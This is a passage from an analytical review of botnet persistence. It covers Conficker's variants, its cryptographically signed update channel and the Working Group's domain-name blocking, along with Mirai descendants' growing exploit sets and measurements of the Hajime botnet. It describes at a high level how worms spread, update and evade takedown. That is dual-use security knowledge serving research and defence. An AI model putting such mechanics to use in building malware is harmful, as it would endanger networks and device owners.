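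The model's account of the decline is just as uncertain. For mid-2013, the preferred version implies that owners cleaned about 4.2% of the infected machines each week while the worm infected nearly as many others, about 3.5%, so the average infection would last 24 weeks. If the worm had instead stopped spreading altogether, the same net loss of 0.7% a week would mean that the average infection lasted about two years and nine months. The simpler SIR model, which leaves out reinfection, fits the worldwide count as well as the SIS version does, with one fewer parameter.

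Märtens and colleagues say that constant spread is unlikely to hold over long periods. Their most interesting evidence for reinfection is a single provider's network where infections rose again after the peak, a rise the SIR model cannot produce. Such rises were rare and appeared only in noisy data on individual networks, never for a whole country.

### Reinfection or neglect

It is better to judge the added vectors by which ones the worm was using. Batchelder and colleagues analysed three weeks of reports from Microsoft's security software, collected after the USB update of February 2011. Attacks through passwords or a user's own access rights made up 60% of the incidents, the exploit 20% and USB sticks 6%. The other 15% were infections the software found when somebody first installed it.

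The mix depended on the kind of computer. The table below gives the attacks that Microsoft's software blocked.

| Attacked computers | Passwords and user access | Exploit | USB sticks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows XP at home | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Windows XP in companies | 88% | 12% | None |
| Windows 7 at home | 85% | None | 15% |
| Windows 7 in companies | 100% | None | None |

Without the added vectors, Conficker would not have attacked Windows 7 machines and would have made far fewer attacks inside companies. But its USB attacks on Windows 7 would have failed, because that system did not run programs from USB sticks the way earlier versions did.

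Batchelder and colleagues also describe how servers were reinfected. Antivirus software would clean a shared folder on a server, then an infected computer would connect and put the worm back. They often traced the source to an organisation's backup system, where companies tend to relax security. The backups then copied the worm onto clean servers. This gave Conficker what they call "staying power in data centers".

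The 60% is not a reliable estimate of the password vector's share of the outbreak. Most of the reports are of attempts that antivirus software stopped. Microsoft recognised password attacks by a scheduled task that the worm leaves behind to reinfect the machine at regular intervals, so one persistent case may have produced many reports. Most importantly, the reports come from computers with working antivirus software whose owners had agreed to share data, so they include few of the neglected machines, which may have held most of the infections.

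The evidence for neglect is also strong. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated notifications. Many of the infected computers had other problems. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. Matching the two day by day gives 6%, still far more than one would expect from two rare infections. Home internet providers hosted about three-quarters of the infections in countries without a cleanup scheme in 2013, whereas reinfection through shared folders mainly affects companies.

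Neglect probably explains most of the long tail of infections, and reinfection probably explains the persistent ones in offices and data centres. But neglect alone doesn't explain the size of the outbreak. Variant A had levelled off at about a million addresses, and the Conficker Working Group estimated seven million infected computers at the peak. If the added vectors caused the whole difference, they made the outbreak about seven times as large. With a half-life of a year and a half, the larger population would take a little over four years longer to shrink to any given size. That is an upper limit, because variant B had other improvements and the two figures come from different counts. Still, a higher peak can prolong an outbreak considerably when the decline is this slow.

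The sinkhole logs could provide a sharper test, because variants A and B called different web addresses and the logs could show how quickly each declined. If variant A, which had only its exploit, declined as slowly as variant B, the extra vectors did little to prolong individual infections or replace lost ones. Asghari and colleagues pooled the variants because their question was about countries. The test would be imperfect because infected machines still accepted the exploit from other copies of Conficker, so some may have switched from variant A to variant B.

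### How many are left

Published totals for Conficker range from about 600,000 to 25 million, mostly because people counted different things. Internet News' *Researchers* reports a figure from a July 2009 talk by Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure. Shin and Gu's *Conficker and Beyond* uses sinkhole logs from eight days in January 2010. *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016) gives a count for 2016. Hypponen's figure and the 2016 count both come from the Conficker Working Group.

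| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 July 2009 | Over 5.5 million | Active addresses | Internet News |
| 1–8 January 2010 | 24.9 million | All different addresses over eight days | Shin and Gu |
| October–December 2011 | 1.7 million | Computers with Microsoft security software, infected or merely attacked | Batchelder and colleagues |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Estimated infected machines | Asghari and colleagues |
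| Six weeks at the end of 2014 | 12 million | All different addresses over that time | Asghari and colleagues |
| June 2016 | About 600,000 | Addresses still sending Conficker traffic | Lemos |

The two totals for 2014 describe the same outbreak but differ by a factor of twelve, mostly because infected computers changed addresses. In Shin and Gu's data, more than 60% of the addresses in one Vietnamese block of 65,536 showed up as victims within eight days. It is much more likely that a smaller number of infected computers moved around inside the block than that so many separate computers had the worm.

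Microsoft's total for late 2011 was about 100,000 higher than the previous quarter's, while the sinkhole count was falling. Microsoft's total includes computers that blocked an attack, so it can rise when more people install the software. The share of attacks is even less informative, because Conficker scans constantly and a few infected machines produce a lot of attack traffic. In March 2016 the security company Check Point attributed 20% of the attacks it recognised to Conficker, while F-Secure put the worm at about 0.6% of the malware it had detected at the end of 2015. Sean Sullivan of F-Secure told Lemos that a law firm's internet telephones kept failing until he found old Windows XP computers with the worm on the same network.

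The figures for 2014 and 2016 are the best remaining pair to compare. At the median rate of decline, a million machines in September 2014 would have shrunk to about 440,000 by June 2016. A count of 600,000 suggests a half-life nearer two and a half years. The decline may have slowed, as one would expect if the better-kept computers dropped out first, but the gap could also come entirely from the difference between counting machines and counting addresses.

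Later totals are hard to compare with these. Shadowserver, which supplied Shin and Gu's sinkhole data, announced a public dashboard in its *News & Insights* in September 2022. The dashboard offers two years of figures by country for many threats, so it is a good place to start a new estimate.

Explanations for the remaining infections have hardly changed since 2016. That year Joe Stewart, a member of the original Working Group, told Lemos that many owners of infected computers had pirated copies of Windows, had turned off updates and had no reason to fix anything. "So we just have to wait for hard drive failure," he said. Trend Micro's researchers, quoted in CyberScoop (2017), attributed the infections to unsupported and unpatched systems on organisations' networks.

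Owners of factories and other industrial sites often can't remove old worms even when they want to. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a specialist in industrial security, says that companies installing network monitoring for the first time in years often find 10 to 70 different worms, and that some of the infections are more than ten years old. The infected computers are too old for current security software, and they run essential equipment, so taking them out of service would be costly and dangerous.

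## Remote updates: what Conficker gained from them and how they can fail

Conficker's authors sent new versions of the worm to infected machines at least twice, in March and April 2009. Neither update made the worm last longer. The March update probably shortened the infections it reached, because it replaced a version that could spread with one that could not. The machines the authors could no longer update kept infecting others for years.

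### The forecast of 2002

By 2002 a few worms could receive commands or updates from their authors, but defenders could easily cut the connection. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver mention Goner, an email worm that listened on a chat channel, and Sonic, which fetched updates from web pages. Defenders tracked the channel and removed the pages.

Staniford and colleagues expected a later worm to work without a central server. Each copy would be able to contact some other copies and would run only commands cryptographically signed by the worm's author. The author could send a command to any one copy, which would check the signature, pass the command on and carry it out. They simulated a worm with a million machines in which each copy's only contacts were the machines that it had probed or infected, or that had probed it. By the time the worm had infected 95% of the vulnerable machines, the average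 copy had four contacts, and further scanning would add more.

The part of the forecast that matters most for a worm's lifespan is that its author could send new exploits to surviving copies. Even if only a few thousand copies survived, an exploit for a new flaw would let the worm break out again from all of them at once. However, Staniford and colleagues wondered whether a worm author would get the cryptography right, since home-made cryptography often has weaknesses that defenders can use.

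Conficker matched the technical side of this forecast almost completely, but its authors are not known to have sent out an exploit for a new flaw.

### How Conficker fetched its updates

Variants A and B each used the date to compute their own daily list of 250 *domain names* (the parts of web addresses that somebody has to register). They took the date from popular websites, so a wrong clock on the infected computer did not matter. Variant A went through its list every three hours and variant B every two.

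Anyone who worked out the lists could register a name, so the worm had to check that an update came from its creators. Porras and colleagues describe the procedure. The creators computed a digital fingerprint of the new program, encrypted the program with the fingerprint as the password, and signed the fingerprint with a private key that only they held. Every copy of the worm contained the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The infected machine used this key to recover the fingerprint from the signature, decrypted the program with it, and computed the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints did not match, the machine discarded the file.

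Staniford and colleagues' doubt about cryptography turned out to be partly right. Variant B made its fingerprints with MD6, a method published only weeks earlier, and the inventors' code for it contained a programming error. In *Conficker C Analysis*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) confirmed that variant B had the same error but found that nobody could use it to take over infected machines. Variant C included the inventors' correction.

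Conficker had other ways to receive new code. After infecting a machine, it patched the Windows flaw in memory, which kept rival worms out but still let in attacks that looked like its own. One infected machine could therefore install a new copy on another. Variant B++, which appeared on 16 February 2009, extended this so that a machine would fetch and run any signed program it was pointed to.

Variant C had a longer list of domain names and let infected machines exchange files directly. Each copy generated 50,000 names a day, with endings that belonged to 110 different registries or countries, and tried 500 of them. Copies found each other by scanning the internet. They needed no starting list of contacts because they could work out from a computer's address which ports a copy there would be listening on. A machine that had received a signed file could pass it on to others.

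| Variant | First seen | Domain names per day | Other routes for new code | How it infected new machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250, all tried | A new copy from another infected machine | Exploit |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250, all tried | As A | Exploit, shared folders, USB sticks |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | The same 250 as B | Signed programs from any address | As B |
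| C | 5 March 2009 | 50,000, of which it tried 500 | Signed files from other machines running C | None |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None listed | Signed files from other infected machines | Exploit |

The longer list made blocking harder but also made each name less useful to the worm's authors. With A or B, a single registered name would reach nearly every infected machine that was switched on that day. With C, if each machine picked its 500 names at random, one name would reach about 1% of the machines, and reaching half would take about 70 names. But 1% might have been enough, because those machines could pass the file to the rest.

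### The contest with the Working Group

Defenders had tried registering a botnet's domain names before. In late 2008, after the servers controlling the spam botnet Srizbi were shut down, the security company FireEye registered Srizbi's domain names. This kept the botnet's operators out for about two weeks, but FireEye did not have the money to keep registering names, and the operators regained control, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 members of the working group.

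The effort against Conficker nearly ran into the same problem. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) says that a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day, largely at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for relief, and ICANN agreed to waive its fees. On 3 February, ICANN staff met in Atlanta with law enforcement, security researchers and the companies that run endings such as .com and .org. When the Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every Conficker name for the next ten days.

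Variant B++ appeared four days later. Porras and colleagues thought it might be a response to the block, because its new routes did not need domain names.

On 6 March a member of the Working Group found that a decoy computer infected with variant B had received a new file, variant C. Porras and colleagues traced the start of this update to the evening of 4 March in California and suspected that it had come through domain names that were supposed to be blocked. The Rendon Group gives two dates, 10 and 17 March, on which the defenders failed to register a name and more machines moved to C, but elsewhere it mentions three missed names. The first upgrades came before either date, so a third missed name around 5 March would fit, although the Rendon Group does not report one.

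The second mistake shows up in independent data. CAIDA could recognise variant C's packets by their destination ports, and it recorded the most machines sending them on 17 March. Its total for that day was nearly three million, which is hard to reconcile with the Working Group's figure of just under a million upgraded machines. CAIDA did not correct for changing addresses. It also writes that its program listed the packets' destination addresses, which would be the telescope's own. Unless that is a slip in the description, the figure does not count infected machines.

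The defenders had very little room for error. Between 12 February and 17 March, variants A and B generated about 17,000 domain names. The defenders lost nearly a million machines through three missed names, which would be fewer than one in 5,000. The Rendon Group attributes the failures mainly to human error among volunteers who often had full-time jobs. On 19 March, one volunteer wrote to the others that they had lost the battle over the move to variant C.

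Variant C was due to start contacting domain names from its daily list of 50,000 on 1 April. The Working Group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block the names. Piscitello reports that some would not do so without a court order. Some of the names Conficker generated already had owners. Its list for 13 March included one that belonged to Southwest Airlines. The airline pointed the name at a sinkhole because millions of infected computers could otherwise have contacted its website.

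Nothing happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders had blocked every domain name, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that a few countries considered the blocking illegal. Conficker's authors did not need the names anyway, because on 7 April they sent variant E to machines running C by having infected machines pass it directly to each other.

Variant E installed Waledac, which sends spam, and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten people into paying for it. It also resumed attacks on the original Windows flaw. On 3 May it deleted itself and left variant C in place. The Rendon Group thinks Conficker's authors had probably rented the botnet to another criminal group. No later update is known.

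### How much control the authors lost

The Working Group considered its blocking of domain names a success, and it did work for variants A and B. After March no more of their names are known to have slipped through, and Conficker's authors could not use them to send those machines anything. The block on variant C's names achieved much less. Variant E arrived a week after that block began, and the block would not have prevented another update like it. Some members of the group suspected that C's 50,000 names were a decoy to keep them busy.

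Even Conficker A and B still had the opening through which infected machines accepted new copies of the worm. The worm's authors could, in principle, have scanned for these machines and upgraded them one at a time, but there is no evidence that they tried this on a large scale after April. The Rendon Group thought that they did not seem to have tried their hardest, and Conficker Working Group members it interviewed said that a truly determined author would have found a mistake to exploit.

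Conficker's authors may have stopped updating the worm for several reasons. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest, the worm was on national television, and they had probably made some money in April. Nobody had identified them when the history was written, so we can't tell from its interviews why they stopped. The lack of updates after variant E shows that they did not use the routes they still had, but it is poor evidence that a blocked channel can't be used again.

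### Variant C could not infect new machines

Variant C is a natural experiment because it had the best update channel of any version but apparently no way to spread. Porras and colleagues took its code apart and did not find the exploit, the attack on shared folders or the code for copying itself to USB sticks. They warned that Conficker's creators could restore all three with one upload. The Rendon Group, drawing partly on Microsoft's information, lists only update routes for C. Microsoft's 2011 reports, described earlier, also list no attacks by this variant.

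Piscitello writes that variant C spread in the same ways as B and also through exchange between infected machines. This is probably a mix-up over names. His entry is dated 20 February, when Microsoft received the variant it called C. That variant, which SRI called B++, did spread like B. Piscitello notes that the labels become confusing at this point.

CAIDA reports that C's machines sent packets only to each other and did not probe for the Windows flaw. Its traffic figures are weak evidence for this, because until 14 April it limited how much traffic it recorded to the port that Conficker attacked. That port received 48% of the other packets in an hour of November 2008, 29% in March 2009 and 54% in late April, after variant E, but both the fall and the rebound could be effects of the limit. SRI's honeynet provides better evidence, because the number of addresses probing it for the flaw fell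 from 5 March onward as C's own traffic rose.

Märtens and colleagues assume a constant infection rate for the whole worm. This cannot be right for the about a million machines that moved to variant C, because their infection rate was zero except during the few weeks when variant E was active.

### C declined while A and B grew

In April 2009 the Working Group counted 1.2 million addresses with variant C and about 3.4 million with the other variants. By the end of the year, one count had risen and the other had fallen.

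| | Variant C | Variants A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could infect other machines | No | Yes |
| Could still receive updates from the authors | Yes, from other infected machines | Not through the domain names |
| April 2009 | More than 1 million addresses | About 3.4 million addresses |
| November or December 2009 | 300,000 to 400,000 addresses | About 6 million addresses |

The Rendon Group's figures for late 2009 imply that variant C had a half-life of roughly four to six months, compared with a year and a half in the median country after 2010. CAIDA saw an even steeper fall at first, from 14 million packets an hour on 18 March to 7 million on 25 April. However, 18 March was a Wednesday and 25 April a Saturday, when many office computers are off. Porras and colleagues also found that a newly started copy of C scanned heavily for about two hours and then slowed down, so a day with many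 fresh upgrades would produce unusually heavy traffic. For both reasons, the address counts are a safer guide to the decline than the packet counts.

Because C could not replace lost machines, its decline gives a fairly direct estimate of the cleanup rate, which sinkhole data for the other variants cannot provide. Its half-life of five months corresponds to owners cleaning or retiring about 3% of infected machines a week. If owners did the same for A and B, those variants needed roughly 34,000 new infections a day to replace their losses and still grow by 2.6 million addresses in about seven months.

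The antivirus company Symantec estimated in May 2009 that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. Because the two numbers come from different methods, and the first treats addresses as machines, a match within a factor of two is as close as one could expect. The match suggests that new infections and reinfections, rather than neglect alone, kept Conficker A and B going in 2009. The 3% is also not far from the 4.2% that the model by Märtens and colleagues implies for mid-2013, though that figure has its own problems.

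There are several reasons to be careful with the comparison:

- Nobody assigned machines to variant C at random. They were computers that ran B and happened to be online when a name was free. Computers that people use every day may also be the ones that people repair sooner.
- Variant C attracted far more publicity. News reports before 1 April told people to check their computers, and just afterwards a member of the Working Group published a web page that let users see whether they were infected.
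- Some countries stopped cooperating with the block on C's names. If the sinkholes had received fewer calls as a result, the count would have fallen without any cleaning.

The last of these probably had little effect. Each machine running C tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so more than 99% of the machines that stayed on long enough to finish their list would contact a sinkhole that held only 1% of the names.

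C was also harder to remove than B, which should have made its infections last longer. It deleted the restore points that let users return Windows to an earlier state, prevented the computer from starting in safe mode, and checked every second for 23 kinds of security tools and shut them down. If C's infections still disappeared so quickly, it is hard to explain the contrast with A and B by anything but C's missing vectors.

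### Growth without an operator

In the study by Asghari and colleagues, infections in the typical country peaked at the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the Working Group had blocked the domain names. The Rendon Group reports that the numbers for A and B had levelled off by late 2009, so growth was probably slow or uneven by then. In both accounts, a general decline had not yet begun.

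In the SIS model, an outbreak can continue after the worm loses its operator. Blocking updates stops the operator from changing the infection rate β or the cleanup rate δ but leaves both at their current values, so a worm above the threshold keeps growing until it runs short of vulnerable machines. Variant B already had its three vectors when the block began, so it could keep spreading without further updates.

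Conficker's authors could have used the update channel earlier to turn machines with variant A into machines with B, but the evidence is against a mass conversion. Porras and colleagues had not confirmed any use of the domain names by the worm's authors when they described A and B, and the daily count of machines with A held steady after B came out. B seems to have spread mostly by infecting machines itself. The attack vectors added in B prolonged Conficker more than any other change, but the update channel probably did not deliver them.

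This limits what we can learn about updates from Conficker. Variants A and B lasted for years without any, but nobody sent them a new exploit, so Conficker does not test the scenario that Staniford and colleagues feared most. Variant E came closest, since it let machines running C attack the Windows flaw again, but that flaw was not new. E lasted less than a month, and C still declined.

The sinkholes also received the addresses of infected machines through the update channel, but the Working Group made little use of these addresses for cleanup. Members described the cleanup as an "absolute failure" or "barely even touched", and some wished they had contacted internet providers systematically from the beginning.

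### When an update ends a botnet

A channel that updates a worm can also deliver a program that removes it. Variant E had a removal date built in, so Conficker's authors could presumably have removed the whole botnet in the same way. Two other botnets ended, at least for a time, through their own update channels.

Mozi, a descendant of Mirai that infected routers and video recorders, had run without its operators since their arrest in June 2021. It stayed stable through two years of ordinary restarts and repairs, but in August 2023 its activity collapsed, first in India and about a week later in China. ESET found that somebody had sent the infected devices an update that stopped the worm and took its place, which largely shut Mozi down within weeks. The update also switched off some services and closed ports on the device. It carried a valid signature, so the sender must have had the operators'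 private key. ESET suggested that the operators themselves had sent it, or that the Chinese police had made them cooperate.

The police did something similar to Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly through email attachments and rented access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. Infected computers fetched their updates from those servers, so the German police could send them a file that removed Emotet on 25 April. This cleared the existing infections, but the people behind it and its code remained, and Emotet returned with new infections in November 2021.

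The Conficker Working Group controlled domain names that millions of infected machines contacted every day for updates, but it could not use them to send a removal program. It lacked the private key needed to sign one, and the machines would have discarded a program without a valid signature. In the Emotet case, by contrast, the police had captured the operators' own servers, and whoever stopped Mozi had the operators' key.

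The signatures also protected the infected machines from other criminals. Without them, anyone who registered one of the worm's domain names could have taken over a large botnet, and the defenders' mistakes in March could have let in strangers as well as Conficker's authors. Porras and colleagues judged the scheme generally robust against direct attack, but several members of the Working Group told the Rendon Group that a skilled organisation might hijack Conficker with considerable effort, and described ways of doing it.

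The law was another obstacle. Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, who later led the Working Group, argued in a Canadian newspaper in October 2009 that a law against running programs on other people's computers without permission had stopped researchers and governments from releasing countermeasures. That law would still have applied if someone had broken the signature. A removal program sent to millions of computers could also have crashed some of them, and Conficker had infected hospital equipment.

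The police made arrests in 2011, but no signed removal program followed. Anyone who still has the private key could presumably send a removal program or a new exploit to any machines still running variant C.

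## Mirai's descendants and the addition of new exploits

Mirai's descendants have gained dozens of exploits from many different people since 2016, whereas no Conficker update is known to have added an exploit for a new flaw. Mirai's descendants are therefore the best evidence of how new exploits affect a worm.

### The original worm and its source code

The original Mirai tried factory passwords over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a computer by typed commands, and needed no software flaw. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues) cites an earlier study that put the number of infected devices at 200,000 to 300,000 for most of 2016, falling to about 100,000 in 2017.

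Paras Jha released Mirai's source code on an online forum under the name Anna-senpai. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, Mirai's three creators hoped that many imitators would hide them from the police. The FBI still traced the worm to them by January 2017, and all three later pleaded guilty.

Imitators appeared almost at once. In October 2016 someone who has never been identified used Mirai's code to attack Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, making Amazon, Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. Censys recounts that a version of Mirai took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline that November.

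### The turn to exploits

Versions of Mirai increasingly began to use publicly available exploits at the end of 2017, according to Nigam of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks (*New Mirai Variant Adds 8 New Exploits, Targets Additional IoT Devices*, 2019). In 2018 more and more versions carried several exploits at once, so one botnet could infect several kinds of device.

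Adding new exploits to Mirai became common in late 2017, but at least one operator did so much earlier. Herwig and colleagues recorded a version of Mirai attacking a flaw in the remote setup service of home routers on 26 November 2016, eight weeks after the code became public.

*No Spring Chicken* (Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough count of exploits in this malware. It covers about 14,900 malicious programs for household devices, from Mirai and 25 other families. The programs came from decoy devices in Japan, a public list of malware download addresses and an older collection covering 2015 to 2018. The researchers ran the newer programs in an isolated environment, recorded their attacks and took apart one program from each group of similar ones. They then wrote a signature for each exploit and searched the older collection for matches.

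They found 63 exploits aimed at 68 flaws. Mirai programs were the first to attack 64 of the flaws. All the programs from 2015 and 2016 relied on guessing passwords, and exploits appeared from 2017:

| Year | Exploits in use | Flaws they attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 10 | 8 |
| 2018 | 15 | 15 |
| 2019 | 26 | 27 |
| 2020 | 58 | 63 |

Part of this growth comes from the method. The signatures came from programs collected after August 2018, so the search would have missed an exploit that operators tried in 2017 and dropped. The sample for 2020 also drew on two collections instead of one. The claim that no program before 2017 used an exploit is wrong for Mirai as a whole, because the router attacks of November 2016 used one.

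The number of exploits in a single program is a better sign of change. The maximum rose from nine in 2018 to 35 in late 2020, although most programs still had only one or two.

### How many exploits, and how old

Nigam's variant, which its operators put on a server in May 2019, had 18 exploits. Eight were new to Mirai and attacked wireless presentation systems, television set-top boxes, smart home controllers and similar equipment. The table compares it with four later botnets. It includes RondoDox because of its size, but *The Industrialization of Botnets*, a report by Verma, Patel and Dulude for the security company Trend Micro, does not describe RondoDox as a descendant of Mirai.

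| Botnet | Active | Exploits reported | Year of the oldest dated flaw | Shortest delay after disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 42's variant | May 2019 | 18 | 2014 | Not reported |
| RondoDox | 2025 | More than 80 | 2017 or earlier | Under 12 hours |
| Zerobot | From December 2025 | At least 5 | 2017 | About a month |
| tuxnokill | 2026 | 3 | 2023 or earlier | A year |
| Evooo1Bot | From July 2026 | 10 | 2007 | Probably six months or more |

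The years are approximate because they come from the flaws' catalogue numbers. One number in the Delft data starts with 2013, but its entry dates from 2019.

The largest sets of exploits have clearly grown, but botnets from 2026 show that a few are still enough to begin spreading. Help Net Security's *New Mirai variants target routers and DVRs in parallel campaigns* reports that tuxnokill spread through a flaw in D-Link routers that nobody had exploited in the year since its disclosure. The same attacker also tried older flaws in TP-Link and ZTE routers.

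*Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform* (Lefton, 2026) describes attacks on decoy systems run by Akamai, an internet services company. In mid-January 2026, Akamai first saw Zerobot attack a July 2025 flaw in a router and a December 2025 flaw in n8n, software that companies use to automate office tasks. Zerobot also attacked flaws from 2017, 2021 and 2022. Akamai sees only the attacks that reach its decoys, so Zerobot may have begun using the two newer flaws somewhat earlier.

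Trend Micro's figures suggest a much faster pace, with an average of 72 hours between a flaw's entry in the US national database and its first use by a botnet, but this is not a reasonable estimate for botnets in general. The average can hardly cover all 97 flaws in Verma and colleagues' data, since many date from years before the botnets existed. Their table also shows RondoDox exploiting one router flaw before its entry in the database, while their text says this happened within days afterwards. RondoDox itself probably is quick to exploit new flaws.

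In a 2022 study, Al Alsadi and colleagues found an average delay of 29 months between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation, with a median of 26. The estimate falls to 129 days when limited to the 20 flaws disclosed and attacked during the two years their decoys were collecting malware. That figure is biased downwards, because a flaw disclosed in 2019 and first exploited in 2021 could not appear in it.

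Delay in adding an exploit matters less for a worm that attacks home routers than for one that attacks office servers, because the exploit works just as well two years later if the router's owner never installs the patch. Speed still helps an operator infect a well-kept server before its administrator patches it, or a router before a rival infects it.

### What each new exploit did to Hajime

To tell whether a new exploit prolongs a botnet's life, researchers have to measure the botnet before and after the exploit is added, not just count its exploits. Herwig and colleagues did this for Hajime, which appeared at about the same time as Mirai and competed for many of the same devices. Hajime never attacked anyone, and its author claimed in a message that he was protecting the devices.

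Devices infected with Hajime found updates through the public network that BitTorrent users rely on to locate files. The researchers joined this network and listed the infected devices every 16 minutes. Each copy of Hajime generated a cryptographic key, so the researchers could count copies by their keys and avoid the errors of counting internet addresses. A copy created a new key after a restart or major update, which is why the researchers collected 10.5 million keys in four months but never found more than 96,000 copies online at once.

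Hajime's operator sent no updates between 30 October 2017 and 17 March 2018. When the measurements started in late January, about 40,000 infected devices were online, and that number barely changed for two months. On the afternoon of 24 March, the operator released an exploit for MikroTik routers, taken from leaked CIA tools. Infected devices looked for updates at midnight UTC, and the number online rose within the hour.

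| Time in 2018 | Infected devices online |
| --- | --- |
| Last hour of 24 March | 42,674 |
| First hour of 25 March | 71,026 |
| Start of 26 March | 93,467 |
| 31 hours after a second exploit, released on 8 May | 95,746 |
| 31 May | 42,042 |

The second exploit attacked a type of fibre-optic router through flaws that a security firm had published ten days earlier. Hajime's size spiked again, then fell by more than half in about three weeks. By the end of May it was back to its size before the two exploits.

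The new exploits reached different devices from the old ones. In Russia the number of infected devices rose from about 500 to nearly 6,000 within ten hours of the MikroTik update, while the numbers in South Korea, Turkey and Mexico hardly changed. Most of the devices that the fibre-router exploit added were in Mexico. Censys identified 0.8% of the devices as MikroTik the day before the first exploit and 80% the day after. The 80% figure must be too high for the whole botnet, because the botnet had only roughly doubled, so about half its devices were new. Censys probably recognised MikroTik routers much more easily than the rest.

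Herwig and colleagues do not explain why the gains disappeared. Owners or internet providers may have fixed the routers. Rival malware could also have taken over some of them, since Al Alsadi and colleagues found the fibre-router exploit in Mirai and two other families. Hajime seemed to last longer on the MikroTik routers than on other devices. The median infection lasted 5.6 hours before the first exploit and 6.9 hours afterwards, and the share that lasted more than a day rose from 18.3% to 23.7%. However, the operator also released code on 26 March that let some copies survive a restart, so the exploit may not be the reason infections lasted longer.

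An earlier exploit had a similar effect. On 11 January 2017 the operator released an update with the router attack that Mirai had used in November 2016. Herwig and colleagues could measure its effect because routers without the flaw treated the attack text as the name of a time server and tried to look it up. These lookups sent the text, which contained the attacking device's address, to the root servers of the domain name system. The number of attacking addresses recorded per 20 minutes rose from 2,275 in the two hours before the update to 4,031 in the two hours after. The operator seems to have switched the exploit off between May and July 2017.

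An exploit can double a botnet in hours, but in the one case with good data the increase lasted weeks. Hajime's size was steady before March 2018, which suggests that it would not have shrunk soon without the new exploits. It also lasted for years after its last update with the vectors it already had. Böck and colleagues still counted about 14,000 devices then, a third of the number in May 2018, although the two counts used different methods.

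Hajime had an unusual operator, so its growth may be a poor guide to the growth of botnets that spread more aggressively. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger et al., 2025) reports that Satori, a descendant of Mirai, infected more than 250,000 devices in its first twelve hours and peaked at almost 700,000. That peak would be more than twice the size of the original Mirai, but such counts are often based on IP addresses and may be too high.

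### How long an exploit stays in use

Al Alsadi and colleagues measured the time between the first and last program in which each exploit appeared. Only five exploits clearly vanished after a short period, which suggests that operators rarely give one up. However, they also write that attackers abandoned about half of the exploits, and they give two averages for an exploit's lifespan, 23 months in the results and 38 months in the conclusion.

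The higher average is impossible given the study's yearly counts. Only ten exploits were in use in 2017, at most 15 more could have started in 2018, and at most 26 in 2019. Even if every exploit had appeared in January of its first year and stayed in use until data collection ended in October 2020, the average would be at most about 26 months. The 23-month figure may also be a little high. But most exploits were still in use when the study ended, so their true lifespans are longer than it could measure.

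More recent botnets also use old exploits. The 2022 study found an exploit for a Huawei home router in 921 programs, more than any other. The flaw became public in December 2017. Nexcorium, a Mirai variant from 2026, still includes an exploit for it, according to Help Net Security. Two of the ten flaws that Evooo1Bot exploits, in Netgear routers and in Mitsubishi industrial equipment, are also on the 2022 list. The oldest of the ten, in an Alcatel telephone system, has a catalogue number from 2007.

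An exploit's long life shows that people keep copying it, but it is weaker evidence that the exploit still infects many devices, because keeping an old exploit takes an operator only some scanning time. Nigam writes that operators keep the exploits that infect the most devices and retire the rest. The eight new exploits of 2019 fit this quite well. Only four attack flaws on the 2022 list, and each of those appeared in one to four programs. Most exploits added to Mirai have probably failed in this way, and the famous ones are exceptions.

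*Bin there, target that* (Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Delft, modelled how often exploits appeared in malware from 2018 to 2021. Exploits were more common if the device was widespread and if somebody had published demonstration code, and less common if a patch existed. The severity of the flaw made no significant difference. The model explained 38% of the variation. Al Alsadi's dissertation, *From Disclosure to Exploitation* (2025), which draws on this work, adds that attackers prefer flaws that are difficult to patch. This suggests that how long an exploit lasts depends mostly on the devices, which also fits Conficker.

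### Whose lifespan is long

Mirai is ten years old, but no botnet built from it is known to have lasted that long. The table shows how much their reported lifespans vary.

| What lasts | How long | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One infection | Hours | Hajime, with a median of 5.6 hours in March 2018 |
| A botnet with central servers | Months to years | Mirai's first operators, caught about six months after they wrote it |
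| A botnet without central servers | Years | Hajime, from 2016 until at least 2023 |
| An exploit | Years | The Huawei exploit, public in 2017 and still in use in 2026 |
| The family | Ten years so far | Mirai and its descendants |

Mirai and Hajime differ partly because of how they deliver their copies. In the router attacks that Herwig and colleagues recorded, Mirai had victims download the worm from the operator's server, while Hajime had them download it from the infected device that was attacking them. If police seize the server, a Mirai botnet of this kind can no longer infect anything, and it loses each device that restarts. Hajime could keep infecting devices without its operator.

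Botnets also lose devices to each other. After infecting a device, Hajime closed four of the network ports that it and its rivals used to get in. RondoDox removes competing malware, and RedTail, another botnet in Trend Micro's report, runs a script that looks for Mirai by name and deletes it.

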